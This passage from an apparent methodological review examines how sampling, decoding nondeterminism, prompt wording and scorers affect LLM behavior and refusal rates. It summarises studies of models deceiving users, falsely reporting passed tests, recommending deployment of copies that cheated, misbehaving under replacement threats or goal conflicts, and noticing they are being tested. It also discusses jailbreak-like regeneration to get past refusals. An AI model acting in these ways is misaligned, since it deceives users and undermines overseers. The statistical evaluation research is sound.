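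The choice of labels also affects how many requests appear to change label. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label at least once in 20 responses. Counting partial compliance as compliance lowers this to 17.8%, and counting it as refusal lowers it to 11.4%.

### Different texts at temperature 0

The 7.8% at temperature 0 needs some explanation besides the scorer, since greedy decoding makes no random draws and the seed should have no effect. Larsen compared the texts directly and found that Llama 3.1 8B gave identical texts across the five seeds for 73.4% of requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. These figures measure implementation nondeterminism, which arises when rounding differences change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

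Most of these differences in text did not change the label. Qwen 2.5 7B gave at least two different texts for 722 requests, but only 72 of these requests, or 10%, got different labels. Some of those label changes were probably scorer noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, about 44 of 233 such requests, or 19%, got different labels. Both models ran in the same software on the same type of chip, so the gap between 73.4% and 17.6% must have something to do with the models and what they write. Longer responses or more frequent near-ties could explain the gap, but Larsen did not test either explanation.

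Larger effects on scores are possible. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

Engineers can remove much of this variation with the batch-invariant routines that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025. According to Joshi and colleagues, these routines run more slowly because they give up some optimizations. Later versions for vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, are faster but still noticeably slower than the ordinary mode. Larsen used vLLM without determinism settings, so the 73.4% and 17.6% describe a default installation, not the best a tester could achieve.

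Batch-invariant inference makes the outcome of a near-tie between tokens repeatable, but the outcome is still arbitrary. If rounding decides whether a model refuses a request, the model will refuse every time or comply every time on a batch-invariant server, and it might do the opposite on a server with a different chip. A tester who sees five identical responses then can't tell that the request was near the border between refusal and compliance. Sampling a few responses at a higher temperature, or reading the token probabilities, would show this.

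### Agents that fix software

An agent works through many steps, so a small difference has more time to grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported bug in real software, and automated tests check the fix. Each model ran in two scaffolds, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, at both a recommended temperature and temperature 0. Ten repeats of every combination gave 60,000 single-task runs.

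Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Temperature 0 did not narrow this spread. For Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the standard deviation was 0.7 points at temperature 0.6 and 1.2 points at temperature 0.

The spread between runs gives a rough estimate of how much of the variance comes from rerunning the same task. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for programming, solved 20.4% of the 500 tasks at temperature 0 in nano-agent, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between runs. If the tasks vary independently, the average variance within a task is 500 × 0.010² = 0.05, out of a total of 0.204 × 0.796 = 0.16. About 30% of the variance therefore lies between repeated greedy runs of the same task, so the intraclass correlation (ICC) is about 0.7. With exact arithmetic, the share would be zero and the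 ICC would be 1. The estimate rests on only ten runs, so the true share could easily be half or twice as large.

Runs of the same task diverge very near the start of the agent's work. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one pair of greedy runs, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. After "Let me search", it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. After "Let me check", it searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more because early differences accumulate, but they did not vary task length to test this.

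Temperature also changed some average success rates.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Success rate there | Success rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 20.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 22.3% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9% | 35.4% |

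When its temperature was lowered from 1.0 to 0, DeepSWE-preview lost about a third of its successes in one scaffold and nearly half in the other, far more than the spread between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model, while temperature makes no significant difference to Devstral-2. But they lowered Devstral-2's temperature only from 0.2 to 0, which changes its probabilities much less, so it might also respond strongly to a temperature of 1.

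Of the influences in the table, the scaffold had the largest effect on Devstral-2's success rate, larger even than temperature. With the same weights, temperature and tasks, the success rate was 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, so neither figure measures the weights alone.

### From success rates to behavior rates

These are success rates, but people usually want rates for behaviors like deception or tool misuse. Statistically, a success rate is a behavior rate scored by software tests, so the formulas for spread and the warning about temperature 0 apply to those behaviors too. Rounding differences and early divergence also affect any long text, whatever the tester counts.

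A temperature that makes an agent solve fewer tasks might make it deceive users more often, less often or equally often. Sampling can also change an agent's later inputs, because each tool result becomes part of the input to the next step. The programming assistant in the example can falsely report that the tests passed only in runs where they didn't, and sampling can determine whether it writes correct or faulty code. Sampling therefore affects the false report rate by changing both how often the tests don't pass and what the model reports when they don't. A tester can separate these two effects by counting false reports only among runs in which the tests failed or timed out.

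In earlier experiments, published in 2024, Song and colleagues found that greedy decoding usually did better than sampling. They compared greedy scores with the average of 16 to 128 samples per question at T = 1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 58.5% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark with greedy decoding but 31.8% with sampling. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, Qwen2-7B scored slightly above Llama-3-8B with greedy decoding (23.7 to 23.5) but below it with sampling (16.1 to 18.4). The main exception was AlpacaEval, a set of simpler open-ended requests, on which most models scored higher with sampling.

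Scores changed least on tests with short or multiple-choice answers. GPT-4-Turbo scored 82.6% with greedy decoding and 82.4% with sampling on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But a program can fail because of one wrong token. If each of 100 tokens has a 99.5% chance of being acceptable, the whole program is acceptable only 61% of the time. This would explain why sampling lowers scores on programming problems, but it can't fully explain the results for agents, which can notice an error and try again. DeepSWE-preview, for example, did worse under greedy decoding, possibly because greedy decoding led it to repeat the same unsuccessful step, although the researchers did not test this.

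### Whether greedy safety tests hide risk

How a tester counts repeated responses can change a rate as much as the decoding does. At the same temperature, DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% in all five.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy safety tests create an "illusion of robustness". Their comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of responses per request. They took harmful requests from standard test sets and compared one greedy response with eight responses sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. The greedy test counted a failure if its one response was harmful, and the sampled test counted a failure if any of the eight was. The table gives their figures for four of the seven models. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows the harmful rates for a single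 sampled response that would be consistent with the figure for eight.

| Model | Greedy response harmful | At least one of eight harmful | Possible rate for one sampled response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 9.4% to 75% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 30% | 55% | 6.9% to 55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6% | 32% | 4% to 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 3.5% to 28% |

The rate of at least one harmful response in eight is between one and eight times the rate for a single response. For LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, sampling one response might therefore produce harm in as few as 4% of cases, less often than greedy decoding, or in as many as 32%. We can't tell where in this range the rate falls by comparing 6% with 32%. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, sampling does seem to raise the rate, but perhaps only from 3% to 3.5%.

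The paper's theoretical argument has a similar gap. If each response has a probability q of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful response in k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, which is 15% when q = 1% and k = 16. Joshi and colleagues describe the case k = 1 as deterministic evaluation, but a single sampled response is harmful with probability q, whereas a greedy response is harmful either always or never. The rise from 1% to 15% comes entirely from drawing 16 responses instead of one.

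The figures have other weaknesses. In every row of the paper's table, the sampled failure rate equals the greedy failure rate plus the share of requests on which only sampling produced harm. This counts every greedy failure as a sampled failure too, so the sampled rate can never be lower than the greedy rate, even if greedy decoding makes some harmful responses more common. According to the caption, the pattern comes from "our simulations". The paper's safety section also omits the number of requests, so it is unclear how far the results rest on actual model responses.

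Counting the worst of eight responses is still reasonable for some purposes. A person who can regenerate the response needs only one harmful answer, and a single greedy response is weak evidence about that risk. The figure depends on the number of tries as well as the model, so it should be compared with figures for the same number of tries.

### Separating one sample from the worst of ten

Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) report figures in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* that can be used to separate the two effects. They ran seven open models on 2,650 requests, about half of which the models were supposed to refuse, and sampled ten responses per request at each of three temperatures. For each model, they took the requests it refused under greedy decoding and measured how often its sampled responses were also refusals. Three other language models voted on which responses counted as refusals. The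 table combines the results for Llama-3.1-8B on three test sets, in which the model refused 1,110 requests under greedy decoding.

| | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An average sampled response was not a clear refusal | 1.3% | 7.8% |
| At least one of ten sampled responses complied or otherwise failed to refuse | 3.2% | 15.6% |

Switching from greedy decoding to one sample at T = 1 lost 1.3% of the refusals, and counting the worst of ten samples increased that loss by about 1.9 percentage points. At T = 2, counting the worst of ten roughly doubled the loss. The true effect of counting this way is slightly larger, because the first row includes garbled responses and the second does not.

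The failures were also concentrated in a few requests. If every request had the same 1.3% chance of a failed refusal, about 12% of them would get at least one failure in ten responses at T = 1, but only 3.2% did. The worst-of-ten rate depends on how p(x) is spread over the inputs, so a tester can't calculate it from the average rate alone.

The experiment by Howard and colleagues is better evidence than the *Stochastic CHAOS* table that sampling can weaken refusals, but it shows changes in only one direction. Because they selected requests that the model had refused under greedy decoding, sampling could only preserve those refusals or lose them. The model might also have refused some requests under sampling that it had accepted under greedy decoding. Those new refusals could have fully offset the lost ones, so without counting them we can't tell whether the overall refusal rate fell.

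The study also suggests why sampling changes refusals fairly little. A simple classifier using each model's internal activations at the last token of the request predicted whether the greedy response would refuse, with an AUROC above 0.99 for all seven models. The input therefore determined much of the outcome before the decoder picked a token. For Qwen2.5-7B at T = 2, 43% of sampled responses to requests the model refused under greedy decoding departed from the greedy wording within four tokens, but about half of these still opened with a refusal in other words.

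Very high temperatures can also make the output unreadable. At T = 2 with its usual top-p of 0.9, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in 99.97% of responses, so the researchers had to use another rule for cutting off improbable tokens. A behavior rate measured under the original setting would have been based mostly on gibberish, which a scorer might count as harmless.

### When one seed serves every input

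In some of these studies, results vary more between seeds than independent draws can explain. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, Gemma-4-E4B preserved an average of 86.3% of its greedy refusals on 967 requests at T = 2, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points over ten seeds. Independent draws would give at most √(0.863 × 0.137/967), or 1.1 points. The tables of Song and colleagues show a similar excess. Yi-1.5-9B-Chat solved an average of 36.4% of 164 programming problems over 128 runs, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, where independent draws would give at most 3.8.

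The cause may be software that restarts its random number generator for every request, so that hundreds of responses share their first random number. This could also explain the odd acacia figure in the study by Hahm and colleagues. Neither paper tests this explanation, and anything else that affects a whole run would have the same effect.

Whatever the cause, a standard error calculated as if the draws were independent would be nearly five times too small for Gemma-4-E4B. The limit of 0.9 points for Larsen's compliance rate is based on the same assumption, and those requests also shared five seeds, so the true spread could be larger. Testers can avoid this problem and keep the test reproducible by giving each response its own seed and recording it.

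### When the rate moves and when only the labels do

Large shifts in the average appeared where responses were long and the temperature changed a lot, as with HumanEval and DeepSWE-preview, though those two shifts went in opposite directions. Small shifts appeared with multiple-choice answers and with Devstral-2, whose temperature fell by only 0.2. This pattern is consistent with decoding changing the rate when it moves p(x) in the same direction on many inputs. However, the evidence comes from few models and mostly from tests of ability. The clearest figure for refusals is the 3.0% compliance rate at T = 1, which incoherent responses may have lowered.

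Changing the decoding can raise p(x) on some inputs and lower it on others, leaving the average the same. Suppose a choice between two tokens decides the behavior, and p(x) at T = 1 is 30% on half the inputs and 70% on the other half. Greedy decoding changes these values to 0% and 100%. The overall rate is 50% under both methods, yet 30% of sampled responses get a different label from the greedy response to the same input. Equal rates are therefore weak evidence that decoding has no effect. Testing this requires comparing p(x) input by input, and few of the published tables allow that.

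Repeating the same inputs also makes a rate look more precise than it would be for new inputs. In nano-agent at T = 1, the ten-run average for DeepSWE-preview has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points on the 500 tasks tested. On a new set of 500 tasks from the same population, differences between tasks would contribute a standard error of about 1.8 points. The fall from 31.4% to 20.4% is large enough that it would almost certainly recur on such a set. More runs of SWE-bench Verified, however many, could not show whether it would also occur on another kind of task.

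The overall rate also depends on the mixture of inputs. Copyright requests make up 13% of the test set that Larsen used, and with a compliance rate of 46% they contribute 5.9 percentage points to the overall rate. If the set had contained half as many, they would have contributed about 2.9 points, and their contribution would have halved at every seed and temperature. Changing the seed can't reveal this dependence, because every run contains the same 112 copyright requests.

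## Experiments that change the inputs, with and without repeated sampling

To see how a rate depends on the inputs, a tester has to change the inputs while keeping the weights, decoding settings and scorer the same. Some changes should preserve the meaning, such as adding a typo or reformatting the list of options. Others give the model a different reason to act, such as a goal that conflicts with its user's plans. If a typo changes the rate, the test is probably fragile, whereas a change caused by conflicting goals may reveal something about what triggers the behavior.

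Many of these experiments collect only one response per input. They show how much the rate differs between versions of the input, but not how much of the variation among responses comes from sampling. A few collect several responses per input and can measure both.

### Typos, spacing and paraphrases

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues introduced FormatSpread, which measures how much a score depends on formatting alone. It varies details such as separators, capital letters and spacing (Sadrieh, 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning.

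That figure is the largest gap they found, so it is not typical. The gap between the best and worst format also grows with the number of formats tested, so it is hard to interpret without that number. If scores under different formats follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average gap is about 6 points with two formats, 15 with ten, and 25 with a hundred.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight existing tests and tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models on the altered versions. The table gives results for four of the models on the six multiple-choice tests. Each figure is the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original wording to the worst version in that group of changes.

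| Model | Typos and other word-level changes | Spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any of these models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because another language model wrote the paraphrases, which could have made the questions more uniform and easier to read. A single change of any kind altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases.

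The researchers counted a change as meaning-preserving if the right answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. Judges found that 99.8% of the sampled questions met this standard. The standard works for multiple-choice questions but is harder to apply to tests of behavior. An emotional phrase doesn't change the right answer to an arithmetic problem, but it might be a good reason for a model to respond differently to a request for medical advice. A tester measuring sensitivity to wording in a test of refusals or deception has to decide separately which changes should make no difference.

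### Giving the model a different reason to act

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) studied what leads models to do things that people would disapprove of. For the study, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built 11 scenarios in which an AI assistant had a chance to misbehave. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models. The table shows how often five of the models misbehaved in three scenarios. In the second column's scenario, the assistant reviews records of copies of itself that cheated on their tasks.

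| Model | Fails to send an email the user asked for | Recommends deployment despite cheating | Fails to flag a wrong automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4% | 79% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15% | 52% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7% | 14% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 0.5% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 1% | 21% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku misbehaved far less often than Claude Haiku 4.5 in the email scenario and far more often in the other two. Each column covers a different act, so differences between columns don't show a single tendency changing in strength. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some cases in the second and third columns may come from confusion about the task.

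The researchers mainly studied changes within each scenario, varying 12 features. They called six of these features strategic because the features affect whether misbehaving would serve the model's goals. The strategic features included a stated goal, a conflict between that goal and the company's plans, and a threat to replace the model. The other six included instructions to act independently, the amount of irrelevant material, and the name of the tag the model should put around its reasoning.

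They measured each effect as a change in the odds. Doubling the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, from 10% to about 18%, or from 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misaligned behavior, and instructions about acting independently. Stated goals and goal conflicts increased misbehavior in 92% of the cases where they had a clear effect. Changing the name of the reasoning tag, a purely formal change, had very little effect, whereas formatting has large effects in tests of ability. However, one kind of formal change is not enough to show that misbehavior is generally insensitive to format.

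Irrelevant material increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models, decreased it in Meta's, and had almost no effect on Google's. A tester who used only Anthropic's models might wrongly conclude that longer, more realistic scenarios increase misbehavior in language models generally.

Strategic and non-strategic features were about equally useful for predicting misbehavior. For most models, the strategic features contributed between 30% and 70% of the predictive power of all 12 features. These percentages are shares of what the features could explain, not of the total variance, so they can't be compared with an intraclass correlation (ICC).

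Models misbehaved about as often when the act could not achieve its purpose as when it could. In one example, the user was due to meet the recipient of a withheld email later that day. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that prominent parts of the story affect the models more than the consequences of their actions do. They add that they described whether the act could succeed less prominently than the threats and conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs.

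The responses can't show how much of the variation came from sampling. In the scenarios that used all 12 features, the researchers picked one of about 7.4 million feature combinations at random for each response, so even several thousand responses from one model would contain almost no repeated inputs. The design is good for estimating the average effect of a feature over many different inputs, but it gives no direct estimate of p(x) for any one of them.

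The overall rates also depend on how often each feature appeared in the inputs. In the email scenario, Claude Haiku 4.5 reportedly almost never failed to send the email unless the input contained a conflict of goals. Its overall failure rate was 59%, so at least about 59% of its inputs must have contained a conflict.

### Rates that come from searching for a behavior

When Järviniemi and colleagues first ran their scenarios, they usually saw no misbehavior, so they revised the scenarios until it appeared. This is common in research on rare behaviors, but it can produce a false result. Suppose a tester writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to shut the model down, and collects 50 responses to each. If the true rate of misbehavior is 4% in every version, the version with the most misbehavior will typically show about five cases, or 10%. The tester picks that version, removes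 the threat and gets 4%. The threat appears to have more than doubled the rate, but it had no effect, and the 10% was due to chance.

The researchers reduced this problem by testing each revision on random combinations of features and on randomly chosen models. A revision then had to increase misbehavior in general, with or without a threat. This makes their comparisons between features more trustworthy, but the rates still aren't typical of ordinary use, because they come from scenarios revised to produce the behavior. Some models, especially the Claude 4.5 models, also wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test.

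### Making the question harder

A tester can also change how difficult the task is, which changes the question without giving the model a new motive. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models lists of invented people and facts about who could contact whom, then asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Longer chains made the question harder.

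Wu and colleagues looked for two signs of deception. One was answering a hard question wrong but an easier, related question right in the same conversation. The other was systematically favoring one kind of conclusion, such as that the chain was complete. Both signs became more common in most of the models as difficulty increased.

It is less clear that this is deception. A model could overlook a missing link in a long chain but notice it when asked about a shorter one. It would then contradict itself and favor complete chains without trying to mislead. Whatever the score measures, the increase shows that a rate can depend strongly on question difficulty. A "deception rate" from easy questions may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on hard ones.

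### Separating wording from sampling

Each wording of a request is a different input, so a test with several wordings per request can split the input variance further. Let p_ij be the probability of the behavior when the model receives request i in wording j, and let p̄_i be its average over the wordings of that request. For a behavior rate m,

m(1 − m) = Var_i[p̄_i] + E_i[Var_j(p_ij)] + E[p_ij(1 − p_ij)]

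The terms on the right are the variance between requests, the variance between wordings of the same request, and the sampling variance.

Brittlebench ran each wording once, so it could separate the effect of differences between questions from everything else, but not the effect of wording from that of sampling. Its "prompt" share, which includes both wording and sampling, was roughly half of the variance in right and wrong answers for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that these figures are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

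The true effect of wording could be much smaller. Suppose rewording a request never changes model C's p(x), which is 50% on a fifth of its inputs and 0% on the rest. A tester who ran each of many wordings once would see the label change between wordings and attribute 56% of the variance to wording, although all of that 56% comes from sampling.

Two responses per wording would be enough to separate the variance due to sampling from the variance due to wording. Suppose two responses to the same wording get different labels 12% of the time, while responses to two different wordings of the same request get different labels 18% of the time. The sampling variance is half of the 12%, or 0.06. The variance from sampling and wording together is half of the 18%, or 0.09, so wording contributes 0.03.

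For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper bound is probably close to the true value, because Romanou and colleagues ran the model at temperature 0 and mostly asked for a single letter. But the wording share might be different at higher temperatures, where a typo that swaps the order of two almost equally likely answers would barely change how often each appears.

Changes in wording and any sampling noise accounted for over half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions dominated on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. Estimates for the same test can also differ widely between studies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes only 0.5% of the variance on MMLU to the prompt.

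Part of the explanation may be that different wordings affect different questions. Suppose a model answers two questions, getting only the first right with one wording and only the second right with another. Its score is 50% with both wordings, so the wording has no overall effect, but the result on each question changes. Brittlebench counts these changes as prompt variance, whereas an analysis with a separate term for the interaction between question and wording would attribute them to that interaction. Such interactions seem to be common. Sadrieh tested four models with several prompt templates and found that the interaction between template and example accounted for 54% of the variability on individual examples. A single template was rarely the best or worst for every example. Brittlebench also added noise such as typos and stray quotation marks, which can hurt performance more than ordinary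 rephrasing.

### A hundred responses to each prompt

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measures sampling variation directly by repeating each input. The researchers asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten different prompts, and collected 100 responses from each model to each prompt. Each model ran at its provider's default settings. An automated scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response.

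| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Effects of a prompt that differ between models | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated responses from one model to one prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The 10.8% is the remainder after subtracting the other three figures. The shares therefore differed greatly depending on what the researchers measured in the same responses. Several prompts pushed the models toward originality, for example by telling them to avoid generic ideas or to take on the role of a creative person, but none of these prompts addressed the number of ideas.

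The scoring method probably matters as well. A response's originality score was the average over its roughly 48 ideas, so chance differences between ideas partly cancelled out. The number of ideas was a single count, with no averaging. A tester who labels a whole response as deceptive or honest also gets only one result per response, so the sampling share for originality is a poor guide to the share that tester should expect.

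These percentages include differences between models, which do not exist in a test of one model. If we leave those out and count the model-specific effects of a prompt as prompt effects, then for a single model, on average, prompts account for 82% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling for 18%. For the number of ideas, the figures are 31% and 69%. The sampling share for the number of ideas has doubled only because the total no longer includes differences between models.

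The choice of prompts affects the result too. The set contained a plain baseline, five prompts with a particular strategy, and four with minor changes such as typos or a new order. Prompts would probably have explained a smaller share of the variance in originality if the set had contained only minor changes. Every prompt was about a plastic bottle, so the experiment can't show how much results vary from one object to another.

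### Agents that answer the same questions 64 times

Mustahsan and colleagues measured the ICC of AI agents on questions from GAIA and FRAMES. The 165 GAIA questions require reasoning and tools and have three levels of difficulty. The 50 FRAMES questions, chosen at random from the full set, require facts from several documents. The researchers ran most questions 64 times. On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models, so differences between runs of the same question accounted for 29% to 50% of the variance. On GAIA, it ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on the hardest questions, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on the easiest.

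Mustahsan and colleagues treat a higher ICC as a sign of a more consistent agent. Their results for the hardest GAIA questions show why this interpretation can be misleading. The last two rows of the table can be calculated from the accuracy and the ICC.

| | GPT-4o with search | GPT-5 with search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6% | 44.2% |
| ICC | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Sampling variance | 0.043 | 0.092 |
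| Chance that two runs of a question get different labels | 9% | 18% |

GPT-5 had the higher ICC, but its results changed between runs about twice as often as GPT-4o's. GPT-4o got nearly every question wrong on nearly every run, so its results varied little between questions or between runs. Its few successes were irregular, so most of that small variance came from repeated runs. GPT-5 solved some questions reliably and others only sometimes, which increased both the variance between questions and the variance between runs. A rare behavior can likewise have a low ICC even when its labels hardly ever change.

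The model's random draws are also not the only source of variation between repeated runs. The agents searched the web, another language model judged their answers, and a run that exceeded 120 seconds counted as wrong, so a slow website could turn a success into a failure. Variation from any of these sources lowers the ICC, so one minus the ICC only roughly measures the share of variance due to sampling.

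### Comparing two models on the same questions

The shares change again when a tester compares two models. Wang recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and averages the differences. If the same questions are hard for both models, the differences between questions largely cancel, but the sampling noise remains because each model's answers are drawn separately.

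If two models behave exactly like model C on every input, sampling accounts for 56% of the variance for either one alone. In a paired comparison, sampling accounts for all of the variance, because the two models have the same p(x) on every input.

Wang gives approximate standard errors for comparing two typical models on the 164 problems of HumanEval. Squaring them gives variances, which show how pairing changes the share of variance due to sampling.

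| Comparison | Standard error, one response per problem | Standard error, many responses averaged | Share of variance from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 4 points | 56% |
| Paired | 4 points | 1 to 2 points | 75% to 94% |

On the math problems of MATH-500, the standard error from sampling was typically more than twice the standard error from the choice of questions, which puts sampling's share of the variance above 80%. For two versions of a model trained differently from the same starting weights, the ratio on the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified was about six to one, which puts the share at about 97%. Some of that share may come from small changes in the weights, because Wang also averaged over neighboring training steps. The percentages are rough because Wang rounded the standard errors.

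Given these figures, repeating inputs is more useful for comparing two rates than for estimating one. A developer who wants to know whether an update increased false reports can send the same 200 inputs to both versions. If the versions are similar, most of the remaining error in the measured change comes from sampling, and repeating the inputs will reduce it. Each version's own rate would still be uncertain because it is estimated from only 200 inputs.

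### When the scorer changes the labels

In a test of safety labels, Messing varied the scorer, which stayed the same within each experiment described so far. He paired 36 prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, with responses from four models and dropped three refusals, leaving 141 prompt-response pairs. Three language models judged whether each response was safe. Each judged every pair under five wordings of the task and three temperatures, eight times per combination, for a total of 50,760 judgments.

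The interaction between response and judge accounted for 43.9% of the variance, the largest share. The wording of the judge's instructions and the judge's temperature each contributed less than 5%. The judges roughly agreed on how many responses were safe, about 94%, but not on which ones. For example, two judges could each mark six responses in 100 as unsafe, with only three in common. Both would give an unsafe rate of 6%, but a developer who wanted to fix the unsafe responses would get two different lists.

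Messing varied wording and temperature only for the judges and kept the tested models' responses fixed, so the results do not show that these factors matter little for safety. Any sampling variance in the tested models is included in the differences between the 141 responses and cannot be separated from them. The experiment does show that repeating a judgment with the same judge can make a result seem more certain than it is. Messing calculates that using one judge instead of three would roughly double the variance of the overall result.

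With only three judges, the result could depend on which ones he chose. Leaving out each judge in turn gave a share between 33% and 45%, so no single unusual judge explains the result.

### When the agent's setup varies

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied most of the setup at once. Their agents had to find and run a suitable specialist model for each of four scientific tasks, such as using images to estimate the distances of galaxies. The researchers varied the information in the prompt, how the agent's reasoning was handled, the instructions to check the answer, the time limit and the size of the underlying model. This gave 432 combinations per task, and they released 18,240 runs.

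About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same combination. The information in the prompt had the largest effect of the five features, which included the time limit and the size of the model. The agent's prompt ranged from the task alone to the task with a full recipe for solving it, so the size of this effect is not surprising. The underlying models all came from one family, Qwen3.5, and a wider choice of models might have changed the order of the features.

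The effects also depended on each other. Extra time helped mainly when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it, so no single number describes the effect of time. Telling agents to check their answers hardly changed how they checked, but giving them a dedicated checking tool did. In a test of false reports, the same instruction in a system prompt might also do less than a change to the tools.

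The 54% covers only runs that the researchers counted as genuine attempts, in which the agent submitted an answer and scored clearly above a trivial level. If some combinations caused more complete failures than others, the figure leaves out part of their effect. The time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes also made the result depend on how fast the computer happened to run.

### Adding spreads from different temperatures

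To compare the effects of wording and sampling, a tester has to measure both under the same decoding settings. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did not do this for their open models. They asked 12 models ten questions from surveys of human values, about subjects such as religion and national pride, to see whether a model's apparent culture was more than noise. For the open models, they measured the spread between seeds with ten responses to one prompt at temperature 1, and the spread between wordings with 30 prompts at temperature 0. They then added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the spread between models.

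The two spreads do not add up to one total. Suppose a model must answer yes or no, and it says yes 60% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with another.

| | Variance from wording | Variance from sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Temperature 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Sampling measured at temperature 1, wording at temperature 0 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.49 |

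The last total is impossible for a yes-or-no answer, whose variance can't exceed 0.25. It counts nearly the same variation twice, because greedy decoding has already turned the sampling variance into differences between wordings. Adding standard deviations instead of variances inflates the noise estimate further, but Nguyen and Ahmad accept this to be deliberately cautious.

The paper is less clear about the commercial models. It describes them as running at their default temperatures throughout, but also Claude Sonnet 4.6 as fully deterministic, with no spread between seeds on any question. If a model did sample its answers to the 30 wordings, the spread between wordings would also include sampling noise, as in Brittlebench.

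By their measure, noise exceeded the spread between models for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. That count is hard to interpret because it depends on the mixed total. A tester could avoid this problem by sampling several responses to each of several wordings at one temperature. The effect of tone does not depend on adding the spreads. Changing the tone of the prompt from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about as far as some countries are from each other, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by only 0.1.

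### Why the shares disagree

Repeated runs account for 11% of the variance in the originality of ideas, 54% in the scores of scientific agents, and about 97% in one paired comparison of programming models. These results are compatible, because the share can vary widely between tests of even a single model. The invented programming assistant has a 2% chance of giving a false report to a patient user and a 34% chance of giving one to a user pressing for a release. The table shows the share of variance that comes from sampling in different tests of this assistant, assuming that a choice between two tokens decides the outcome.

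| Test | Behavior rate | Share of variance from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of inputs from pressing users, T = 1 | 10% | 79% |
| Half of inputs from pressing users, T = 1 | 18% | 83% |
| Only pressing users, T = 1 | 34% | 100% |
| A quarter from pressing users, plus a tenth of all inputs on which it always gives a false report, T = 1 | 19% | 41% |
| A quarter from pressing users, T = 0.5 | 5% | 84% |
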